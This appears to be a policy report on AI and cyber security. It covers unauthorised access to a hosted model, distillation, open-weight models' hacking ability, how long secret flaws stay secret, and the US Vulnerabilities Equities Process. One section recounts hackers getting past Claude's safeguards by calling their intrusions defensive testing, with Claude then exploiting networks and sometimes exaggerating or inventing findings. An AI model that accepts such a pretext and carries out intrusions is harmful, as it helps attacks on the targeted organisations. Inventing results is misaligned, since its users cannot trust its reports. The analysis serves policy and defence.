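Staff at AI firms can also steal designs that help a rival build or run models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. Like Schulte and Williams, he had permission to see the files he took. He pasted the text into a notes program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. The charges did not concern model weights.

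### Access to a hosted model

Someone who breaks into an account on a hosted model needs only an internet connection to use the model, because the provider supplies the computing power. The provider can end access at any time, but the intruder keeps whatever exploits or advice the model has already produced.

A provider can cut off all access to an AI model, as Anthropic did after a US government order in June 2026. The Commerce Department told the company to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Even companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access.

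In April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Bloomberg reported that a small group was using the model without permission. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the story, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. The group had reportedly used Mythos continuously since its release and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks.

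Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson said the breach did not affect Anthropic's own systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the intruders may also have had access to several other Anthropic models.

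The reports describe people using Mythos through a hosted service, and none of them mentions copied weights. Some headlines called this a leak or a hack, which makes it sound as if the group took the model itself. The unauthorised use very probably happened, since Bloomberg gave specific details and Anthropic's response did not contradict them. The claim that nobody used the model for attacks is less well supported, because only Anthropic could check it against its records.

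Customers can also collect a hosted model's answers and use them to train a rival, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Banning the accounts stops further collection but doesn't recover the answers already collected. Distillation may transfer hacking skill less well than other skills, because a model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples to copy. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in writing exploits.

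### The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and had high confidence that the group was responsible.

The hackers built software that divided an intrusion into smaller jobs and passed them to Claude. They got past its safeguards by telling it the work was defensive security testing. Claude looked for weak points, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

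Other researchers questioned parts of this account. Anthropic did not explain how it had calculated the 80 to 90%, and a count of tasks is a poor measure of how much the human decisions mattered. The company published no addresses or file signatures that other companies could look for on their own networks. It also had to correct its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the tools were mostly unsophisticated and open source. Claude often exaggerated or invented findings, so the hackers had to check its work.

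These doubts are about how independent and skilful the system was. They give little reason to question whether the campaign happened, because Anthropic ran the service and could see the requests. That visibility also let Anthropic ban the accounts, which it could not have done if the group had been running copied weights.

A later case suggests that one person can now do more. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a campaign in early 2026 in which a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations. In less than two months, the attacker broke into hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizen records.

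### HexStrike AI, Villager and Cobalt Strike

Attackers can also use AI tools that security professionals built for penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to break into its own network. They did the same with Cobalt Strike, a commercial program from 2012 that imitates an intruder already inside a network. Criminal gangs and state hackers made unlicensed copies and used them in real attacks, including ransomware attacks on hospitals.

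Reducing this misuse took years. In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, the company that sells Cobalt Strike, got a US court order against servers that ran unauthorised copies. In 2024 police led by Britain's National Crime Agency helped take down nearly 600 more. Fortra said in 2025 that it was seeing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier. The copies had to communicate with control servers, which investigators could find.

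HexStrike AI is free, open-source software that connects a language model such as Claude or GPT to more than 150 existing security programs. In late August 2025, Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a product that companies use to manage network traffic. Within hours, members of criminal forums were discussing how to attack it with HexStrike AI, according to the security company Check Point. Some claimed success and offered to sell access to hacked devices. Check Point's evidence was mainly these forum posts, and forum sellers often exaggerate, so the case is stronger evidence of interest than of successful attacks.

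The Chinese group Cyberspike published its tool Villager in July 2025 on PyPI, the library that Mythos 5 later used to spread its malicious package. The security company Straiker found that Villager uses DeepSeek models to plan and run attacks, and that it was downloaded about 10,000 times in its first two months. Researchers and automated systems also download packages, so this figure is not a count of attackers. Straiker called Villager a likely successor to Cobalt Strike but did not describe a confirmed attack using it.

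Fortra could refuse a licence to a suspicious customer and go to court over unlicensed copies. HexStrike AI and Villager are free to download, so their users need no licence. If a user connects one of them to a hosted model, the model's provider may notice and close the account. A user who connects it to an open-weight model avoids that check too.

### The lead over open-weight models

An agency or laboratory may gain little by guarding a secret model's weights if anyone can soon download an equally good model. The gain depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

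In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In one, the model had to write exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

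The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The testers gave each model initial access to the network, which had no active defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

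The assessment doesn't state the lead in months, but AISI's earlier results on the same network allow a rough estimate. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps, and that Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. Kimi K3, released in July, did slightly better than Opus 4.6, so it was about five months behind.

That estimate comes from one simulated network. In the exploit-writing test, Kimi K3 scored 32% because it got through some of the earlier stages, but it never produced a complete exploit. GLM-5.3 came out in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done in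 April. By that measure, the lead was four to five months.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of Z.ai's model, GLM-5.3, but others also found the model strong. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports on tests by Irregular, the company behind the evaluations in which Claude models reached real systems. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading models still did better.

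AISI and CAISI each compared GLM-5.2, the previous Z.ai model, with older closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from several tests. In December, AISI returned to the question with harder simulated networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Source of the estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lead |
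|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) or Opus 4.5 (November 2025), depending on the test | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Comparison of Kimi K3 with AISI's earlier results | Kimi K3 (July) | Opus 4.6 (February) | About 5 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 (August) | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
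| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |

Barry's figure may be higher partly because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. A reasonable estimate of the lead is about five months, with a likely range of four to seven. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lead of six to ten months.

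A closed model's lead can shrink in months without shrinking in capability. IAPS cites a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months, where they used to double every eight. At the faster rate, a lead of four to seven months makes the closed model 2 to 3.4 times as capable, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 times when the lead was six to ten months and the rate was slower. This calculation is rough because the studies measure capability in different ways.

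AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models, which are among the newest closed models, broke into it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

Developers of open models can try to limit their models' hacking skills, but Moonshot's attempt had a limited effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

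A five-month lead helps a software maker that can update its product automatically, because it can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before others have an equally good one. It helps a power station much less. In a survey that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations that run industrial equipment installed patches at least once a month, and most sectors patched quarterly or less often. Operators that patch quarterly might get one or two chances to do so before a similar model became public.

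By October, public models were already good enough to change the risk. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of critical flaw disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He thought the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise with this wave, but that the extra patching work looked like "the system working".

The objection is therefore right about old models. By September 2026 a thief had little reason to steal Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 was free and could do similar work. But a thief would take the newest model, possibly an unreleased one, and could use it in secret for months before anyone else had its equal. A laboratory that cannot protect its weights would lose that advantage with each new model. Other developers may also be catching up partly through distillation, in which case better protection of hosted models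 would lengthen the lead.

The same limit applies to the flaws an agency finds with a secret model. If an agency keeps a flaw secret because no other model can find it, the agency should expect that reason to hold for only about half a year.

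## How long a secret flaw stays secret

Half a year is short by past standards. The NSA used the flaw behind EternalBlue for more than five years before it told Microsoft. Every extra year gives other people another chance to find the flaw or steal it.

### The cost and value of another year

Suppose the agency in the Northmoor example has a working exploit and must decide whether to keep the flaw for another year. Its choice depends on four quantities:

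- p, the chance that someone else finds the flaw during the year
- q, the chance that someone steals the agency's whole stock of flaws during the year
- v, the value of a year's use
- H, the average harm if someone else gets the flaw, beyond any harm that would have followed disclosure

If p is 10%, the flaw has a 90% chance of staying secret for one year. It has the same chance of getting through the next year, so its chance of lasting two years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance that nobody finds it in t years is (1 − p)^t, and the chance that somebody does is:

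1 − (1 − p)^t

Theft works the same way, with q in place of p. The agency keeps its secret for a year only if nobody finds the flaw and nobody steals the stock. The yearly chance of losing it, r, is therefore:

r = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

Another year's use is worth v and causes r × H of harm on average, so the agency should disclose the flaw when r × H is greater than v. If r is 10%, for example, it should disclose when the harm would be more than ten times the value of a year's use.

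This rule assumes that p and q stay the same from year to year, and that finding and theft are independent. If v and H are constant too, the answer never changes, so a flaw worth keeping for one year is worth keeping for ever. But the target may replace its server, or a published flaw may draw other researchers to the same part of the code, and the agency then has to redo the calculation.

Applying the rule also requires measuring v and H in the same units, and nobody has a good way to compare the value of a foreign minister's emails with the harm of a cancelled surgery. H is also an average over finders who would use the flaw very differently. A researcher who reports it to Northmoor ends the agency's access but protects the hospitals, while a ransomware gang attacks them. If nine out of ten finders report the flaw and the other is a gang, H is roughly a tenth of the harm the gang would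 do.

### RAND's study of 207 exploits

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the records of a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for products from 64 makers. Ablon and Bogart found that about 40% of the flaws had since become public.

Many of the exploits still worked when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research that counts each case for as long as researchers observed it. They applied it to the 127 exploits with suitable dates, 63 of which had become public. Half of the exploits lasted more than about five years, a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

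The average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. To calculate it, the researchers had to assume that the risk of discovery stayed constant after the observation period.

The study's other well-known figure is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws in a year. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into one-year periods, removed exploits that had already become public, and calculated the share of the rest that became public in each period. The median was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods.

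The figures 5.7% and 6.9 years measure different things, though people often quote them together. If outsiders found 5.7% of flaws every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies about a 13.5% chance each year that a flaw's life ends.

Much of the gap comes from which exploits the researchers counted. The yearly figure included flaws in unmaintained products and flaws that makers had accidentally removed while rewriting code. In the survival analysis, which left these out, 26 of the 127 exploits, about 20%, became public in their first year. For a new flaw in a product that its maker still maintains, 13.5% is therefore a better estimate of p than 5.7%.

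Ablon and Bogart thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold, but it came from a single group, which withheld an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because they were too sensitive. An exploit may combine several flaws and stop working when someone finds one of them, so it can become useless while its other flaws are still secret. Some of the flaws counted as secret may also have been known to people who told nobody.

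At least one exploit seller reported shorter lifetimes. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the company Exodus, put the average closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Part of the disagreement may be about what ends an exploit's life. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the product's code changed, and that independent discovery was less common. Such a change ends the agency's access without revealing the flaw to anyone else.

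### Duplicate reports in Chrome, Firefox and Android

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a software maker. It covered only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, where it also covered medium-severity ones.

| Product | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
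| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These numbers come from the paper's October 2017 revision. The original version, which people still cite, used more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. The authors then found that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They corrected the Chrome and Firefox figures by about three percentage points each and dropped an estimate that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered.

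The revised rate is probably still too low. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count mostly covers the period between the first report and the patch. A flaw that an agency keeps secret stays unpatched, so others have longer to find it. Software makers also keep poor records of duplicate reports. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so even this well-known case is missing from the data.

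Other features of the data raise the rate. Researchers follow each other's work, so some discoveries that look independent are not. Flaws that are easy to find also get more duplicate reports. At Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who report flaws, the duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down. If intelligence agencies mostly keep flaws that are hard to find, their rate may be lower than Chrome's.

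### Why the two studies differ

The two teams asked different questions. Ablon and Bogart started with one group's secret exploits and checked whether the same flaws had become public. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that had already been reported and looked for a second report from anyone. About 60% of the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study attacked products whose source code is private, mainly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues' dataset consists of open-source software, whose code anyone can search.

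The gap is also narrower than the usual comparison of 5.7% with 15% to 20% suggests. The more suitable figure from the RAND data is 13.5%, and the corrected figure from the duplicate reports is 12.7%. They are close partly by luck, since the first is a yearly rate and the second is the share of flaws that someone reported again, usually before a patch. Still, neither dataset gives much support for a p as low as 5.7% in a product that many people examine.

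Both studies also fail to measure what matters most, how often hostile agencies find the same flaws and tell nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry about this, whereas the RAND study measured how often flaws became public. Hostile agencies might find fewer of an agency's flaws than the public does, because they have fewer people, or more, because they look for the same kind of flaw. The Shadow Brokers' leak gives a small hint, since someone had already found one of five serious flaws in it being used in real attacks. Herr and colleagues warn against reading this as a rate of 20%, since nobody knows how much of the NSA's stock the leak contained.

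### Fifty flaws held for three years

An agency that holds 50 flaws for three years can expect to lose some of them. The table applies the formula above to several values of p. The last column assumes q is 5% and gives the break-even point, which is how many times a year's value the harm must be to outweigh the benefit of keeping a flaw.

| Yearly chance p | Basis | Flaws others find in three years | Break-even harm |
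|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, yearly median | 8 | 9.6 times |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 17 | 5.9 times |
| 13.5% | Ablon and Bogart, from average life | 18 | 5.6 times |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, top of original range | 24 | 4.2 times |
| 50% | Illustrative | 44 | 1.9 times |

No study has measured the 50% figure, which illustrates the effect of much faster discovery. The 5% for q is also illustrative, because agencies do not publish how often thieves succeed, and some thefts go unnoticed.

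Even if each flaw has only a 5.7% chance of being found in a year, there is about a 95% chance that someone else finds at least one of the agency's 50 flaws in the first year. The agency cannot know in advance which flaw it will be or who will find it.

If q is 5%, the chance that a thief takes all 50 flaws within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The expected loss is seven flaws, close to the eight lost to rediscovery at the lowest p. But a theft would give one enemy all 50 flaws together with working exploits, and software makers would have to produce dozens of patches at once. Someone who rediscovers a flaw usually has only that one and may still need weeks to write an exploit.

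If the agency split its stock into five separate stores of ten flaws each, and thefts from them were independent, it would have a 54% chance of losing at least one store in three years, but almost no chance of losing all five. The average loss would stay at seven flaws. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since one trusted employee might have access to every store.

EternalBlue shows how large H can be. Suppose losing a flaw always did as much damage as NotPetya, which the White House put at more than $10 billion. With p at 5.7% and q at 5%, keeping it would cost over $1 billion a year on average. Most lost flaws do far less damage, but a few flaws in software that nearly everyone runs could account for most of the expected harm from a whole stockpile.

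### When to use a flaw

An agency that keeps a flaw must also decide when to use it, since using it may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a mathematical model of this choice. They consider a "cyber resource", meaning any way into a particular target's computers, and define two of its properties:

- Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
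- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it.

Persistence is roughly 1 − p, though it also falls when the target updates its software for other reasons. The stakes are high in a war and low in a quiet year. The owner knows the current stakes but can only estimate how often they will be high, so the best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it.

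Let A be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. Money and secrets are worth less later than now, so the model multiplies next year's value by a discount factor, w. The value of the resource, V, is then:

V = A × (G + wSV) + (1 − A) × wPV

The first part covers years when the owner uses the resource, gains G and keeps it with probability S. The other part covers years of waiting, when the owner gains nothing and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives:

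V = A × G / [1 − wP + A × w × (P − S)]

The owner tries each threshold and picks the one with the highest V. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. In one version the stakes double with each face, from 1 to 32, because the most important events in world politics matter far more than ordinary ones. Applying their formula to that die, with w at 0.9 and Stealth at half of Persistence as in their main example, gives these results:

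| Yearly chance p | Persistence | Use when the stakes reach | Share of years with use | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.943 | 16 | One third | 27.3 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 8 | Half | 20.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 | Two thirds | 14.3 |

The less time a flaw is likely to stay secret, the more reason its owner has to use it early. The owner loses a lot by using it up in a minor crisis if it would probably have lasted until the next one, but if someone else is likely to find it first, it may be useless by then.

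Stuxnet fits this pattern. Axelrod and Iliev thought it had low Persistence because it relied on four zero-days. If each had a 20% chance of being exposed within a year, all four would have only a 41% chance of lasting that long. The stakes were also high, since delaying Iran's enrichment programme would be worth much less once Iran had a weapon. The model therefore favours using Stuxnet quickly, as its makers apparently did. This is a weak test of the model, however, because it is a single case that Axelrod and Iliev already knew about.

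Stealth has the opposite effect from Persistence, because an owner has less reason to save a resource that is likely to survive use. AI could lower Stealth by making defenders better at noticing intrusions, which would give owners a reason to wait. It could also lower Persistence by making flaws easier to find, which would give them a reason to hurry. In the table, Stealth and Persistence fall together, and the drop in Persistence has the larger effect, so owners have more reason to hurry.

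More frequent use would also give targets more chances to copy the exploit. The model omits this risk because it includes only the owner's gains and losses. An agency that relied only on the model would ignore the risk to hospitals running the same software.

### AI and the chance of rediscovery

Both 2017 datasets cover a period when people and fairly simple programs found the flaws. AI could raise or lower p, depending on whether searching grows faster than the number of flaws that can be found.

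Suppose a browser has 1,000 flaws that six other groups are able to find, and each group finds ten of them a year at random. Each group then has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in a year, and the chance that at least one group finds it, p, is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. If AI lets each group find 100 flaws a year, p rises to 47%. But if AI also increases the number of flaws they are able to find to 10,000, p drops back to 6%. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why a surge in finds does not by itself prove that secret flaws are less likely to stay secret.

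One argument for a higher p is that many more groups can now run searches that once took a specialist team, because models that anyone can download lag the best closed models by only about five months. Another is that the models may well find the same flaws first, since developers train them on much of the same public code and users point them at the same popular products.

Older tools had this effect too. Herr and colleagues note that different parties can find the same flaw with the same fuzzer, a program that feeds junk data to software until it crashes, and that malicious groups are more likely to use a fuzzer if it is widely available. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls Mayhem, the machine that won a US government contest in automated hacking. It found nearly 14,000 flaws in a version of Linux, but only about 250 were new. However,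 Mayhem was far simpler than current models, and the known flaws may have been the easy ones.

The argument that p will fall or stay the same is that the supply of flaws is very large. Models can examine old and obscure code that people found too tedious to read, and combine minor mistakes that seemed harmless separately. Two groups using the same model could then each find hundreds of flaws with few in common. Google also found that AI is changing the types of flaws people discover. If models tend to find different mistakes from human experts, flaws that an agency's staff found by hand may be less likely to be rediscovered than flaws it found with a model. Ablon and Bogart similarly suggested that the overlap in their data was low because fuzzing and manual analysis often find different flaws.

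Healey writes that five years ago attackers took ten months to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and that they now take three hours. Organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. These figures describe flaws that are already public, so they do not directly measure how often people find secret ones. They do show that disclosure has become more dangerous for anyone who patches slowly. Delaying disclosure would not protect them, since they would face the same danger whenever the flaw became public, but an agency may now have more reason to help them patch before the details are released.

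Exploit prices might offer a better clue. They should fall if AI makes exploits easy to produce, and rise if software makers use AI to remove most of the flaws. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that makers could fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. Police forces and intelligence agencies would then compete with those makers for a shrinking supply.

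Green's argument is a forecast, and prices in this market are hard to interpret. In 2017 most exploits sold to governments cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Ablon and Bogart, but sellers told them that exaggerating prices in public was common. Prices could also rise because exploits have become harder to write, even if flaws are as common as before.

The most direct test would be to repeat Herr and colleagues' count on reports from 2026, separating the flaws that AI found from the rest. Until then, the most likely answer is that p has risen most for popular open-source software, where many groups run similar models on the same code, less for products whose code is private, and least for specialised equipment that few people can get hold of. A p of 50% is plausible for an easily found flaw in a popular browser, but there is no good evidence for it across a whole stock of flaws.

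If a flaw was found with an unreleased model, p, the yearly chance that someone else finds it, will not stay constant. Suppose that p is 5.7% until a comparable model becomes public after five months, and 50% from then on. The chance that someone else finds the flaw is then 35% in the first year and 84% within three years. Out of 50 such flaws, others would find about 42 within three years, compared with 44 if everyone had had the model from the start. A short lead is useful to an agency that needs a flaw for a few months, but of very little use to one that wants to store it for years.

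It also matters who finds the flaws. If AI mainly helps software makers, p rises and the agency's flaws expire sooner, but fewer of them reach criminals, so the average harm, H, falls and r × H may hardly change. If AI helps attackers as much as makers, H stays the same and the case for keeping flaws gets weaker every year.

### Whether patching uses up the supply

Fixing one flaw protects people only if attackers can't easily find another. The security writer Dan Geer argued that flaws were scarce enough that the US government could buy them all and have them fixed. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the study of duplicate reports, called them plentiful but unevenly spread. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses computing theory to argue that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws.

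That conclusion is compatible with progress, since flaws can become much rarer without running out. In a doctoral dissertation, Ozment found evidence that people were discovering fewer flaws over time in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security work. This could mean that fewer flaws were left, or that fewer people were looking.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes earlier theoretical work by Garfinkel and Dafoe that connects the supply of flaws to the amount of searching. When both sides search little, the defender has probably missed any flaw that an attacker finds. But a program that never changes has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough could find them all. The defender would then eventually fix every flaw an attacker holds.

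Real programs change, and even security fixes can introduce new flaws. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws to a product each year, and its maker finds and fixes 10% of those present. The number of flaws settles at 1,000, where fixes and new flaws balance. If AI raises the share fixed to 50%, the number settles at 200. Users would benefit greatly, and p would rise for every flaw an agency holds in that product. But the number would go back to 1,000 if AI also led programmers to add five times as many flaws, which could happen if they produce much more code and check it less carefully.

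Healey reports that Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber coordinator, expects AI to clear away old, insecure software like a great forest fire, after which safer programs could grow. But Healey doubts that the protection will reach everyone. Factory equipment, medical devices, satellites and home routers mostly fall outside the systems that companies use to defend ordinary computers. Murphy and Stone cite a British survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

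Some flaws will never get a patch. Of the 207 exploits in the RAND study, 13 attacked products that their makers had stopped maintaining. Ablon and Bogart called these flaws "immortal". Telling the maker about one may achieve little unless someone else fixes the software or persuades users to replace it.

When flaws are plentiful, an agency has less reason either to disclose one or to keep it secret. Disclosure protects users less, because attackers can find another flaw, but the agency also loses less by disclosing, because its own model can find a replacement. When flaws are scarce, each disclosure protects more people, and each disclosed flaw is harder to replace. Scarcity also raises p, because everyone is searching among the same few flaws, so the agency probably would not have kept its secret for long.

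## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a flaw

Whether a flaw seems worth keeping depends on which agency is judging it. An agency that wants to read a foreign ministry's files will value an exploit highly, while one that has to protect hospitals will worry more about what could happen if it leaked. Since 2010 the United States has settled such disagreements through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that each agency has at stake. Britain has a similar procedure. China and the European Union require software companies to report flaws to the authorities.

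### How the American process began

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a secret directive on cyber security, and the planning that followed led to a proposal that agencies review newly found flaws together. The rules took officials about two years to work out and came into effect in February 2010. Most agencies ignored them until 2013. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cyber security, recalls that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws. It did so internally, without sending its decisions to the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers coordinate policy.

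The public learned of the process in 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Bloomberg News reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, replied that the agencies had learned of the flaw when everyone else did. It added that the government had a formal review process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". No published document has confirmed Bloomberg's report.

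The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for the rules and in January 2016 obtained a version with most of the text visible. Civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part and that nobody independent checked their decisions. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's tools. In November 2017 Rob Joyce, the White House cyber security coordinator and a former head of the NSA's main hacking unit, released a new charter. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described it as a response to demands for openness that had grown after the leak.

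### A spreadsheet flaw under the 2017 charter

Under the White House's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the general rule is that the government discloses a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A flaw enters the process if the government learned of it after the original rules took effect and neither the product's maker nor the public knows about it.

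Suppose an NSA analyst finds such a flaw in Gridleaf, a fictional spreadsheet program that most American offices use. The flaw lets an attacker take control of a computer when its user opens a specially prepared file. The NSA wants to use the flaw against a foreign weapons programme, so it recommends keeping it secret.

| Step | Time limit | Gridleaf |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA submits the flaw with its recommendation | "As soon as is practicable" | Monday 2 March |
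| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | One business day | 3 March |
| Agencies with an interest agree or object | Five business days | 10 March |
| Their experts try to reach agreement | Seven business days | 19 March |
| The Equities Review Board decides | It meets monthly | 26 March |
| If the board chooses disclosure, the NSA tells the maker | Seven business days, when possible | 6 April |

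The NSA also runs the secretariat. The board has members from the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA and Cyber Command, and Justice's include the FBI. Several other members do little or no hacking.

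The charter lists four groups of considerations but doesn't weight them. The first is defence. The Treasury points out that banks exchange Gridleaf files all day, and Homeland Security thinks criminals are likely to find the flaw because so many people examine the program. The board must also consider whether attackers will study a patch, and whether enough users will install it to outweigh that risk. Gridleaf updates itself, which favours disclosure.

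The second group covers operational value. The NSA has few other ways into the weapons programme, and it fears that disclosure would prompt the target to search its old email for the files the agency sent. The other two groups cover relations with industry and with foreign governments. Commerce worries that customers abroad would stop buying American software if they learned that the US government had left the flaw open, and State notes that several allies use Gridleaf.

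The experts fail to agree, so the board votes, and six of the ten members choose disclosure. The Defense Department could contest the result, which would send the case to the National Security Council's committees and possibly to the president, but it accepts the decision. The NSA tells Gridleaf's maker about the flaw five weeks after submitting it for review.

The board also has options between full disclosure and secrecy. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or tell the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

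If the board had voted to keep Gridleaf secret, it would have reconsidered the decision a year later, and every year after that until the flaw was disclosed, fixed or publicly known. An agency that learned someone else was exploiting the flaw would have to tell the secretariat, and the members would have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. That safeguard depends on noticing the attack, and the NSA's sensors detected nobody using its lost network tools before the Shadow Brokers published them.

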